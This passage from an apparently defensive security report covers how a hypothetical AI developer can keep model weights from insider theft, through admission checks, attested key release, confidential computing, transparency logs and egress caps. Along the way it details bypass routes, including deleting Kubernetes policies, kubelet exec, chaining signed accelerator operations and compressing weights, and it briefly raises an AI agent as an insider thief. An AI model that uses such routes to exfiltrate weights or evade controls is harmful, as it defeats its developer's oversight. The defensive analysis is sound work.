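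These checks, like any measured boot, cannot show that the approved versions are harmless or detect an attack on the kernel after start-up. Someone who controlled the management system could specify a harmful kernel as the intended one. Google acknowledges that attestation is "only as good as the infrastructure that builds that software".

Google's threat model also includes a physical attack, in which someone inserts a device between the processor and the security chip to obtain the decrypted credential. Newer machines make this harder because the root of trust, the part that takes the first measurements, is in the same package as the processor.

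The hypothetical developer's cloud provider has to check the physical machines. The developer needs its own measurements of the kernel in its virtual machines, and can make the keys that decrypt the weights depend on those measurements.

### Admission checks in Kubernetes

Few companies can build their own Borg, but many use Kubernetes, an open-source system that does a similar job. It runs containers in groups called Pods on a cluster of machines called nodes. Users normally create Pods by sending requests to the cluster's API server, which can run an admission check before accepting them. Without such a check, Kubernetes does not verify who built or signed a container's image.

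*Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes a check that Block, a financial technology company, wrote for its own clusters. When someone asks to create a Pod, the check looks for a signature from the right key on each container image in the Pod. It then compares the signed build details, including the repository, branch and build system, with Block's rules. Each of Block's build systems has its own key. In tests, the check rejected unsigned images, images signed by the wrong build system, and correctly signed images whose details listed an unapproved build system.

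The check must finish within ten seconds. It verifies all the images in a Pod at the same time and caches each result for an hour, because large releases would otherwise overload the services that store signatures and keys. If Block stopped trusting a key, images that had recently passed might therefore still get through for up to an hour.

Google Cloud sells a similar check for customers' Kubernetes clusters, also called Binary Authorization, but it is easier to bypass than BAB. A user can override the policy by adding one label to the Pod's description, according to Google's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*. The image also runs if the checking service is unavailable or takes too long, according to Google's *View audit logs for GKE*.

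| | BAB | Google Cloud's product | Block's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways around the policy | Approved exceptions, or an emergency flag with a justification | A label on the Pod | Exceptions and a list of exempt repositories |
| If the check is unavailable | Blocks the job unless someone uses the override | Lets the image run and logs it | Rejects the Pod, except in parts of the cluster reserved for system software |
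| Who learns of an override | The central security team and the service's owners | Nobody automatically, though the customer can set up an alert from the log | Not described |

The hypothetical developer's inference hosts should reject an image when the checking service doesn't respond. Otherwise, an insider who could overload the service could run any software on them. The developer should also run several copies of the service so that failures are rare. Letting unchecked images run makes sense for a shop's website, where an outage is worse than a small risk of bad software.

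Who can change the policy matters as much as what it contains. Lees and Chuvakin recommend keeping the policy, the list of trusted signers and the signed statements about images in separate cloud projects, so that a developer can give different people control of each. Google Cloud customers can also set organisation-wide rules that limit what an individual project's policy may allow, according to Google's *Use custom organization policies*.

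### What a cluster administrator can switch off

Kubernetes stores admission policies as ordinary objects in the cluster, so an administrator with enough permissions can delete them. Until 2026, no admission policy could prevent this, because Kubernetes did not apply admission checks to the settings that define those checks. If it had, a faulty check could have blocked its own repair. The Kubernetes design document *KEP-5793* calls this limitation the "self-protection gap". A cluster starting for the first time also had no active policies until someone created them.

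In May, Kubernetes (2026) introduced a way to load policies from files on the API server's disk. These policies apply before the server accepts its first request, and nobody can remove them through the cluster's normal interface. They can also stop an administrator from deleting the ordinary policies. The server will not start if a file is invalid. If someone later replaces a good file with an invalid one, the server keeps using the good version.

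The feature moved from alpha to beta in version 1.37 in August (Kubernetes, 2026). It is now on by default but does nothing until someone supplies the policy files. The power to weaken the policy then moves to whoever can edit those files. A cluster with several API servers needs the files on each one, and Kubernetes does not keep them in sync, so an insider might change the files on just one server and send requests there. Kubernetes publishes a hash of each server's policy files, and a monitoring system can compare the hashes to find such a difference.

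An administrator may also be able to bypass the API server. According to the Kubernetes documentation on bypass risks, the agent on each node can start Pods from a local file, and these Pods run even if an admission check rejects them. Someone who can write directly to the cluster's database can create workloads without any admission check or any record in Kubernetes' audit log.

Direct access to a node's agent is the most serious of these risks for a host without a login. The agent can run commands inside any container on its node, so anyone with direct access to it can do much of what a login would allow, again without an admission check or an entry in the audit log. A single permission that appears to be read-only is enough to run these commands. The invented developer should remove the agent's ability to run commands in containers and to start Pods from local files on its inference hosts.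 If the hosts cannot work without the agent's network interface, only the cluster's control machines should be able to reach it.

Google's description of BAB has no comparable list of bypass routes, so the longer list for Kubernetes does not prove that Borg is safer. But BAB has an advantage because a job needs credentials from the same controller that runs the check. Version 1.37 of Kubernetes makes this arrangement easier to copy because it includes a finished system for issuing certificates to Pods through a program the developer chooses. The invented developer could write that program to verify a Pod's image before issuing a certificate, and have its storage service refuse any Pod without one. An administrator who deleted the admission policy could then start an unapproved Pod, but the Pod could not fetch the weights. The certificate program would need separate administrators, since anyone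 who managed both it and the cluster could defeat both checks.

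## Releasing weight keys only to approved software

An insider who gets around every admission check can start an unapproved program, but if the stored weights are encrypted, the program needs the decryption key to read them. The developer can keep that key on a separate system, the key service, which sends it only to hosts that have started approved software. This check still works if the insider controls the whole cluster or has already copied the encrypted weights.

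### From start-up to decrypted weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design for releasing keys this way. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, since renamed Irregular. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar procedure that also covers accelerators. Combining the two, one of the invented developer's hosts would obtain its key as follows:

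1. The host starts with a measured boot, and protected hardware records the hash of each part of the image.
2. The host asks for the key, and the key service sends it a new random number.
3. The host creates a temporary pair of keys. Its hardware signs a report of the measurements, the random number and the temporary public key. The accelerators supply signed reports too.
4. The key service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
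5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends it.
6. The host uses its temporary private key to recover the weight key, then decrypts the weights.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report, as in Google's checks of its machines. The temporary key prevents an insider from forwarding a good host's report and reading the reply, because only that host can decrypt it.

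The measurements have to cover more than the kernel. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can read the plain weights to be inside the boundary the report covers. If the invented developer measured only the boot loader and kernel, an insider could run a different serving program on the approved kernel and still receive the key. The measurements also miss code that someone types in later, because it does not change the image's hash. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ban interactive coding environments from machines with access to protected weights.

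### A release rule

The invented developer's rule might look like this, with illustrative values and shortened hashes:

```
Release the key for model-1 only if all of these are true:
  processor report:    signature valid, from a trusted maker
  accelerator reports: signatures valid, for all 8 accelerators
  random number:       sent by this service in the last 60 seconds
  debug mode:          off
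  firmware version:    12 or later
  image hash:          one of {a93c..., 77d0..., c41e...}
Otherwise, refuse and alert the security team.
```

The debug line matters because debugging tools can read a program's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if software can decrypt the weights in debug mode, someone can probably decrypt them outside the protected area too.

The last condition matters most. The developer could instead accept any image with a valid signature from its image-signing key. Engineers would not have to update the key service for each new release, but anyone who obtained one signature for a harmful image could get the weights.

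A signature rule also accepts old images. If the developer signs three images a week, any of 156 images could receive the key after a year. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call an attack through a flawed old image "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". A minimum version number would block many old images, but a list of approved images can block more. The list above has room for only the current image and the two before it.

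| What the insider can do | If any valid signature is enough | If the hash must be on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Get one harmful image signed | Obtains the weights | Must also get the hash listed |
| Start an old image with a serious flaw | Can obtain the weights | Fails once the developer removes the hash |
| Get a harmful change through review and into an official image | Obtains the weights | Obtains the weights unless the people approving the hash notice |
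| Edit the key service's rule | Can approve any image | Can approve any image |

Listing hashes is safer for weights. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* says that an image's SHA-256 hash must be registered before the service releases production keys. But the benefit disappears if the pipeline that signs an image also lists its hash automatically, since an insider who obtains a signature then gets the listing too. The people who approve a new entry should see evidence from outside that pipeline, such as a matching hash from the second builder.

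If the developer finds a flaw in a listed image, it must remove the image's hash and restart every host running that image, because removing the hash does not take the key back from hosts that already have it. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous checks of hosts' reports, which would help find any hosts the developer failed to restart.

### Who controls the key service

In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over an administrator's account at a developer that uses AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage and the matching key in AWS's key service, then edits the key's policy so that their own account can decrypt the weights. None of the controls on the build pipeline would stop this attack, because it needs no harmful image, no signature and no inference host.

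An engineer who ships the key service's own software has the same power, since a new version could skip the comparison with the list. A bug in that software can do similar damage. If it checks report signatures incorrectly, a harmful image could pass as an approved one.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service.

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
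| The cloud provider's own key service | May already support checking hosts' reports | The provider, or someone who takes over the developer's cloud account, could get the weights decrypted |
| A machine the developer controls | Separate from the cloud account | The developer must protect the keys and check reports correctly itself |
| Inside the protected area on the inference hosts | The key never leaves protected memory | The developer has the same engineering work, and some systems offer no lasting storage for the key |

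Wherever the service runs, the invented developer can divide control over it in three ways. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the second option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That seems too strong, because the developer's own administrators may still be able to edit it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also say that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the third option.

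**Separate owners.** Nobody who can change or sign host images should be able to edit the list of approved software, and nobody who runs the key service should administer hosts. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* similarly has the model's owner build the image and a separate key-release authority run the key service. By default, that authority does not administer hosts.

Three of five approvers could sign each new version of the list of approved software hashes, and the key service would check their signatures. At least one approver should have the highest level of vetting, as Thiergart and colleagues require for operations on weights. As an exception, one person could remove a hash alone, so that the developer can react quickly to a flaw. At worst, that person could stop hosts from restarting.

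The key service needs its own repository, reviewers, builders and signing key. If it shared the host image's pipeline, a build-platform administrator could alter both the image and the service meant to reject altered images. The extra work should be manageable because the key service is a small program that rarely changes.

Something must also check the key service before it receives its keys. The developer could keep a master key in an HSM that releases it only to a listed version of the key service, and require the root key's custodians to approve any change to which version is listed. The developer must still trust people, but only a few custodians make the final decision, perhaps twice a year.

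Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service disconnected until someone needs it. Keeping it disconnected would be difficult for the invented developer. If all 5,000 hosts restart for each of three weekly images (illustrative figures), the service releases the key 15,000 times a week, or about once every 40 seconds. A single improper release would not stand out among so many, so the service should compare each request with the schedule of planned restarts.

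### Confidential computing on processors and accelerators

Once a host has the key, other software on the machine must not be able to read it. Confidential computing protects data in use by running a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of hardware that can report what it is running. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX do this for a whole virtual machine.

The accelerators need protection as well as the processor, because they also hold the unencrypted weights. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA extended the protection to two generations of its accelerators. At start-up, the driver in the protected virtual machine and the accelerator's firmware set up a shared secret key, and the virtual machine checks the accelerator's signed report before running programs on it.

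The accelerator cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory directly. The driver therefore encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The accelerator copies the data into its own protected memory and decrypts it there. The hypervisor can see the bounce buffer but cannot decrypt its contents. Blackwell, the newer of the two generations, can avoid this extra copying if the processor supports an encrypted direct connection.

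The protected mode also blocks the board management controller from accessing customers' data and turns off hardware debugging. In Hopper's eight-accelerator mode, data passes between accelerators unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic and allows up to eight accelerators in one protected virtual machine, which would suit the invented developer's hosts. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to a whole rack. Speed does not seem to be a serious obstacle, since NVIDIA reports minimal slowdown on Blackwell in tests with the Qwen 3.5 model.

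Outsiders have had difficulty checking the design, which *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) attributes to a lack of public specifications and NVIDIA's proprietary components. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that the driver encrypts its commands to the accelerator's firmware but not the data that describes the command queue. It concludes that the design secures bulk data, "but not always the context around it". If the developer relies on these protections, it has to trust NVIDIA much as AWS's customers have to trust AWS.

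A developer that uses several kinds of chip may not have this protection on all of them. The Substack writer elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, reported that Google's TPU accelerators did not support it as of late 2025. An insider could choose the weakest type of host, so the key service should have a separate rule for each type and refuse any host that cannot produce a full report.

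The design protects weights much better against the cloud provider's staff than against the developer's own. NVIDIA states in its trust model that the design does not protect against a malicious image from the model's owner, vulnerable serving code or a compromised key-release administrator. For AI labs with dedicated hosts, NVIDIA offers an arrangement in which the lab controls all the software, and the lab's host software and administrators "remain trusted". Signed reports are still valuable in that arrangement, but only if the key service that accepts or rejects them is outside those administrators' control. Nertney and Mandakolathur also exclude sophisticated physical attacks, so the developer still needs to know who has physical access to the machines.

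This chain also depends on the keys that hardware uses to sign its reports. Someone who stole one could forge a report for any image. Requiring two independent roots of trust, as Apple does, would make forgery harder.

### How approved software can leak the weights

Serving software has to read the decrypted weights and send answers out of the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it must do nothing with the weights beyond what inference requires, but the hardware does not enforce this. A software image containing a harmful change therefore still receives the key if it passed every earlier check.

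The program may also leak the weights because of an unintentional bug. Someone who controls the machine outside the protected area can still send data in, for example by answering the program's requests for network addresses. A flaw in the code that reads those answers could let the attacker run commands inside the protected area, where the weights are. The measurements taken at start-up would not change, so a later report might still look normal.

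Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that the list of outside services the program may contact can become too permissive, especially if nobody updates it with each new version. The hypothetical developer could include that list in the measured image, so that adding an address would change the hash.

### Checking every operation on the accelerator

The host's processor tells the accelerator which operations to run, so an attacker who controls the processor's software may be able to misuse harmless operations. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators themselves to reject unsigned code, but warn that an attacker could still leak the weights by combining individually approved operations.

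A small matrix shows how. A model computes its answers largely by multiplying inputs by weights. If the weights are 3, 5, 2 and 7 and the input is (1, 0), the result is the first column of the weights:

```
| 3  5 |   | 1 |   | 3 |
| 2  7 | x | 0 | = | 2 |
```

Normally, many further steps transform this result before anything leaves the accelerator. But the host can read the weights column by column if it can order the accelerator to copy in an input, multiply once and copy out the result. All three operations could have valid signatures.

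Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent such combinations. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks also depend on the protected area in the host's processor, so a harmful kernel inside that area could still misuse the accelerator. The researchers suggest two approaches.

One option is for the accelerator's firmware to verify the order of operations. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) does this on a Huawei accelerator with modified firmware and drivers. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the operation programs, then uses a secret key to compute a check value over the programs in their intended order. The host loads the encrypted model and queues the operations but cannot read the weights or the programs.

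When the host orders it to start, the accelerator first cuts off the host's access to that memory. It then checks that the queued operations use the right programs in the right order, and decrypts the weights only if they pass. It encrypts the results before the host can read them. In the matrix example, the shortened sequence would fail the check, so the weights would stay encrypted.

Dhar and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 0.028 percent on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.91 percent on a much smaller one. These results are encouraging, but the largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, and their accelerator had 32 GB of memory. The tests do not show how well the method would work for 1 TB of weights spread across eight accelerators that constantly exchange data. Whoever prepares the approved sequence could also include an extra copying step, so the developer would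 need to review and approve sequences as strictly as image hashes.

The other approach is to allow only fused kernels, which combine many operations into one program, and to verify that none of them, alone or in combination, can leak weights. If a single program ran the whole model and returned only the next word of an answer, the host could not stop it after the first multiplication. This approach does not need the accelerator maker's help, but Thiergart and colleagues expect it to complicate the developer's software.

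They list the feasibility of both approaches as an open question. The invented developer cannot rewrite its accelerators' firmware, so fused kernels are the more realistic choice for now. Inference is a good place to start because it runs the same sequence of operations for almost every request. Research code changes too often for fused kernels to be practical.

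## Logging every signed image

Even with all the controls described so far, a small group of insiders could still get a harmful image running. For example, three key custodians could work with the people who approve hashes for the key service. If they sent the image to one host and deleted the records afterwards, their colleagues might never know. An ordinary log offers weak protection because its administrator can edit it. A transparency log is append-only, and other people can detect if an entry is removed or changed. If the key service releases the weight key only for images in such a log, insiders must leave a lasting record of a harmful image before they can use it.

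### Merkle trees and proofs

Transparency logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. Möller, of the company Glasklar Teknik, illustrates this with four entries. With host images as the entries, the tree looks like this:

```
             r
          /     \
        e         f
       / \       / \
      a   b     c   d

a = H(image 1)     e = H(a ‖ b)
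b = H(image 2)     f = H(c ‖ d)
c = H(image 3)     r = H(e ‖ f)
d = H(image 4)
```

Changing any image would change the root hash. The log's operator regularly signs a checkpoint containing the number of entries and the current root hash.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To check image 3, a machine needs only d and e. It hashes the image to get c, combines c with d to get f, and combines e with f. If the result equals r, the log contains the image. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, according to Quipu-Log, a small open-source logging project. The invented developer signs 156 images a year, so its proofs would contain at most 8 hashes by the end of the first year.

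A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose someone saved the root hash, e, when the log held two images. The log now holds four images, and its root is r. The operator supplies f, and the checker confirms that H(e ‖ f) = r. If the operator had replaced image 1, nobody could find a value of f that passes this check.

### Witnesses against a two-faced log

These proofs do not stop the operator from keeping two versions of the log. Hosts could receive a version that includes a harmful image, while the people looking for such images receive one without it. Each version would pass its own consistency checks.

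Independent witnesses make this much harder by cosigning checkpoints. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* from transparency.dev explains that a witness signs a new checkpoint only if a consistency proof connects it to the checkpoints that witness signed before. A machine accepts a checkpoint only if at least k of the n witnesses it trusts have cosigned it.

If everyone requires cosignatures from the same k of n rule, where k is the number required and n is the number of witnesses, two conflicting versions must have at least 2k − n witnesses in common. An honest witness signs only one version, so an attacker has to corrupt every witness that signs both. With 15 witnesses and 8 required cosignatures, corrupting a single witness could be enough. Requiring 12 cosignatures raises the minimum to 9, but then no release can go out if four witnesses are offline.

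Transparency.dev reports that 15 ArmoredWitness devices are in use. Custodians around the world look after these purpose-built machines, but a single team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so an attacker might not need to approach the custodians one by one. For this reason, the project wants more organisations to run witnesses.

The software that enforces such a rule also has to count correctly. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in a Sigstore library that let one compromised log satisfy a rule requiring several. According to transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing*, misuse of a witness's key is particularly hard to detect because witnesses do not store a history of the checkpoints they signed.

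### What a secret signature would now require

Sigsum, an open-source project for logging signatures, assumes in its early design document that an attacker already controls the signing key, the release system and the log itself. The design counts as secure if someone watching the log can discover every signed hash that a user's machine would accept. The design also covers cases where a government forces a company to sign a special version for a few users, as the FBI wanted Apple to do in the San Bernardino case.

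The invented developer could use such a log as follows:

1. The signing service signs an image and submits its hash to the log.
2. The service waits for witnesses to cosign a checkpoint that includes the new entry. In Sigsum's early design this takes up to 5–10 minutes.
3. The developer ships the image together with the inclusion proof and the cosigned checkpoint.
4. The key service checks both before it releases the weight key. It doesn't need to contact the log, so a failure of the log cannot stop hosts from restarting.
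5. Separately, a monitoring program reads every new entry and looks for a planned release that matches it.

If three key custodians sign a harmful image by hand, they can no longer quietly give it to one host, because the key service would refuse an image that isn't in the log. If they log it, the monitor finds an entry that matches no release.

The log is much less useful against an author whose harmful change passed review, because the entry belongs to a real release and looks normal. An image altered by a build-platform administrator would also look normal unless the monitor could compare its hash with the second builder's. An engineer who could change the key service's own software could remove the check.

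Möller says the system aims to detect attacks that use a stolen key but does not prevent them, though detection may deter some attackers. Logging also "falls short if no-one keeps track" of the entries, according to Sigsum's document.

The signing service Sigstore has a public log called Rekor. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) recommends that maintainers monitor such logs for unexpected uses of their signing identity. An attacker can hide other traces of a release, such as build logs or labels in the repository, but cannot delete the entry in the public log. The maintainer still has to recognise the entry as wrong. If attackers published through the project's own release workflow, as they did with TanStack's packages, the repository and workflow would look right, and only an unplanned version number would reveal the attack.

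Sigsum records less than Sigstore. Each 128-byte entry contains only the signature, a hash that identifies the file and a hash of the signer's public key. This makes Sigsum the better fit for a developer that wants to keep its code and internal project names private. Sigstore's advantage is that many build tools already support it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), announced in June 2024, is the best-known AI service built around a transparency log. It handles requests that are too demanding for the models on a user's iPhone, iPad or Mac. A PCC server has to decrypt each request to process it, so Apple needed a way to keep its own staff from reading users' data.

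Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers without a remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Only predefined, audited logs and metrics can leave a server. Apple must sign all code that runs on the server, and the server cannot create new code while running. It therefore cannot compile accelerator kernels on the host, although much other serving software does so.

Apple publishes the measurements of all PCC code in an append-only log. Before sending a request, the user's device obtains hardware-signed reports from several servers and compares them with the log. The device then encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. If an Apple employee started a server with an unlogged version, that server could not decrypt any requests.

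Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. Outsiders can see immediately that a new release exists, but a harmful one could serve users for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, introduced tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple also published the source code of some key components and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. It offered up to $100,000 for a way to run code that a server's report does not show, which is the flaw closest to an insider's secret image.

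The published design does not mention outside witnesses. In the Hacker News thread *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, one commenter welcomed the announcement but hoped Apple would add witness cosignatures to its log.

### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple began moving some PCC work to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA accelerators and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions for hardware that Apple neither builds nor houses.

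The first is an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet, which makes it harder to add a tampered-with machine unnoticed. The second applies to any component that could leak users' data if compromised. Apple requires reports about that component's software to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a key stolen from one hardware maker would not be enough to forge a report.

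Apple also applies its rules on publication and privileged access to everything from the firmware and host operating system up to the application, so it does not rely on confidential computing alone to keep Google's staff out. Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved, wherever it runs. The company said it would phase in the full set of protections over a preview period that summer.

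flyingpenguin's commentary *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that Apple still holds the signing key and offers no reproducible build, so outsiders cannot confirm that the servers run the published source. The hardware ledger does not resolve this objection because it lists machines, not what their software does.

### What outsiders found in PCC

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called the original design excellent from a security standpoint, but said the reports from PCC's hardware give users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys that sign them. Whoever controlled those keys could forge a report that named a logged release while the server ran something else. Trail of Bits also expected Apple's custom hardware and software to be hard to audit, and warned that researchers might have to reverse-engineer the published images. Trail of Bits wrote this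 from Apple's announcement alone, before the research tools came out.

Two years later, in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the system's software on users' devices. Apple had published only part of the source, its builds were not reproducible, and the compiled programs lacked the names that make machine code easier to follow. The researchers confirmed that the devices use the PCC protocol.

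They then altered the tokens that prove a device may use PCC to see which requests still succeeded. A "one-time" token worked between two and five times. According to Apple's documentation, the service checks that each one-time token derives from a longer-lived one, but a one-time token from one Mac worked with a longer-lived token from another. The published source code also checks the longer-lived token's signature, but the servers accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros.

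These flaws concern who may use the service, and none let the researchers read another person's request. But they show how far a running system can depart from its published source and documentation. The signature check seems to be in the program but switched off, which someone reading only the source would not discover.

Another researcher found a gap in the measurements. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, settings files could be added to a PCC server during start-up without being covered by the server's report, so an altered server looked the same as a clean one. One such file made the server send records about users' requests to an outside address. The researcher demonstrated this only in Apple's research environment and received $150,000. Apple has fixed the flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the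 public catalogue of security flaws.

A perfect log would not have helped here, because it would have listed the approved image, and the harmful part was a file outside that image. The invented developer should therefore have its hosts ignore any settings that the logged hash does not cover. The case also supports Apple's openness, since the tools it gave researchers made the discovery possible.

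### Other AI services with logs

Some smaller services go further than Apple in letting outsiders read the code. Tinfoil (2025), which hosts AI models, says it publishes its source code, builds it automatically and records the results in a transparency log. It also says that users' software checks the servers' reports automatically. Anyone checking such a service can start from the source code instead of reverse-engineering compiled programs.

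*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Trail of Bits, 2025), a security review of the system WhatsApp uses to run AI features on messages, lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One issue was that nothing guaranteed the servers' reports were recent. If a client accepts an old report, comparing it with the log shows only what the server ran in the past.

### From users' data to model weights

Apple's log protects users from the operator of the service, whereas the hypothetical developer is the operator and wants protection from its own staff. In Apple's system, users' devices reject unlogged software, and the people who run the data centres do not control those devices. At the developer, employees run the key service that rejects unlogged software.

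Outside witnesses can partly make up for this. If the key service requires their cosignatures, its operators cannot get an image accepted by creating a private version of the log. They could still try to remove that requirement, so changing it should need approval from the root key's custodians. The developer could also log those changes and every emergency override. Möller lists emergency access and shell access among the possible uses of Sigsum, alongside software updates.

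A developer can log every signed image and still keep the images secret. Google's *Transparent Logging* explains that a log can hold only hashes while the files stay in a separate private store. With Sigsum, the signer submits the hash of a file and the log hashes it again, so the log's operator never receives the file. The developer could even use a public log, though competitors would then learn how often it signs something, without learning what it signs.

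It is harder to find someone who can tell a harmful log entry from a normal one. Apple can leave that judgment partly to outside security researchers, but the developer has to choose people it trusts with its code.

| Who watches | What they can compare with an entry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's security team | Planned releases, review records and both builders' hashes | Colleagues of the insider, perhaps with the same account administrators |
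| The team running the second builder | Its own build of the same source | Cannot tell whether the source is harmless |
| An outside auditor | All of the above, under a confidentiality agreement | More expensive, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor |
| The public | Only the number and timing of signatures | Cannot recognise a harmful image |

Google chose an outside auditor, NCC Group, for the first release of Private AI Compute, its counterpart to PCC. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the service, including how it matches programs to a transparency log and whether a crash or an administrator could expose private data. Google says the auditor validated the system's design and that the company plans to let outsiders verify more. A review like this happens once, whereas an auditor watching a log would need a permanent connection to it and someone on call.

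The invented developer should probably have both its security team and an outside auditor read every log entry. There is little to read because it signs only three images a week, whereas the key service releases keys about 15,000 times a week. Either the team or the auditor should be able to block an image alone, since wrongly blocking one would delay a release but wouldn't expose the weights.

Suppliers could log their firmware in the same way. Witnesses have already monitored logs for Android and for a Linux firmware service, according to transparency.dev's list. If the accelerator maker logged every release and the developer's hosts refused unlogged firmware, an employee of the maker could not install a special version on those hosts without leaving a public log entry.

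### How quickly the watchers must act

The same delay in noticing an attack does far more harm when the target is weights rather than user requests. Suppose a harmful release runs on every PCC server for ten days before someone notices. It exposes ten days of requests, or about 3 percent of a year's, and stopping it protects all later ones. The weights stay the same from day to day, so a thief needs to copy them only once, which takes just 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

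Suppose the monitor reads the log every ten minutes, and an engineer needs an hour to confirm that a release was unplanned and block it. If hosts can run an image as soon as it is in the log, the thief finishes copying the weights before the engineer blocks the image.

The key service could refuse any image until its log entry was 24 hours old, which would give the watchers most of a day to block it. An insider acting alone could not fake the entry's age, because a checkpoint that witnesses cosigned yesterday can include only entries that existed yesterday. Each image would be delayed by a day, but the developer could still release three a week. Watchers would also need to be on duty at weekends and on holidays, when an insider would be most likely to attempt an attack.

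Some urgent security fixes cannot wait a day. For those, the key service could accept an image early if both watchers signed a statement that they had examined it. An insider might invent an emergency to pressure the watchers, so they should compare the image with the previous one and approve it only if they can account for every difference.

Without a waiting period, the log is useful mainly as a deterrent and as evidence. Some attackers would act only if they expected to stay undetected (talk about Sigsum at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, 2025). That may well be true of an employee who hopes to keep their job, but it is less likely to be true of someone who plans to leave the country, or of an AI agent that isn't threatened by prosecution. Investigators could at least use the log to find out which image to examine and when someone signed it.

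## Limiting what an approved image can send out

If a harmful image gets past the reviewers, the builders, the release rule and the people reading the log, it will run on inference hosts with the decrypted weights in memory. The thief still has to move 1 TB out over the network. An egress cap, which is an enforced limit on how fast data can leave a host or a protected zone, can slow this down. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* pointed out in 2024 that weights suit this defence unusually well because they are very large files, unlike emails or source code. A developer might be able to set the limit low enough to stop even an attacker in full control of the inference servers from getting the weights out, while customers still receive their answers.

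### Why the cap has to cover the total

The time a thief needs is:

time = size of the weights in bits / (number of hosts × cap per host)

The table applies this to the invented developer, whose figures are illustrative here as elsewhere.

| Hosts sending | Cap per host | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours |
| 1 | 1 Mb/s | 93 days |
| 10 | 1 Mb/s | 9 days |
| 50 | 1 Mb/s | 1.9 days |
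| 5,000 | 1 Mb/s | 27 minutes |

A cap that looks strict for a single host, such as 1 Mb/s, can still let the weights out quickly, because a signed image runs on every host and each host can send a different piece. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of a model, too fast for anyone to intervene. The developer therefore has to cap the total data leaving all its hosts.

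That total cannot be lower than what customers need. Suppose each host produces 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second at busy times, and each token takes four bytes. One host then sends 0.16 Mb/s of text and the fleet sends 800 Mb/s. A thief who could use all of that capacity could send out the weights in 2.8 hours.

Compression can reduce the bandwidth the fleet needs to serve customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* describes compressing answers before they leave the accelerator and decompressing them after they pass the bandwidth cap. Text compresses more than weights do, so the developer can lower the cap and slow a theft without delaying customers. If the text became five times smaller, the fleet would need 160 Mb/s, and stealing the weights at that rate would take 14 hours.

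A thief can also compress the weights before sending them out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports shrinking weights by 16 to 100 times, far more than companies do for normal use, because a thief can accept having to repair the model with further training afterwards. It concludes that thefts that would have taken months might take days. The evidence for the higher figures is thin, since only two small models were fully tested and the larger one lost much more of its ability. Companies also often serve weights in a compact form already, which leaves less to remove. Even so, the invented developer should probably assume that a thief could shrink the weights tenfold, which would cut the 14 hours to less than an hour and a half.

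### The SL5 Standard's cap

The last barrier in the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is an egress cap, a hardware-enforced limit on everything that leaves a "Weight Enclave". The enclave is an isolated part of the network for machines with direct access to protected weights. The cap should make theft too slow to be practical, even if nobody notices the attempt.

They assume that the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and say the developer needs other controls if they aren't. The assumption doesn't hold for the invented developer, which could send out up to 8.6 TB of text a day from a 1 TB model.

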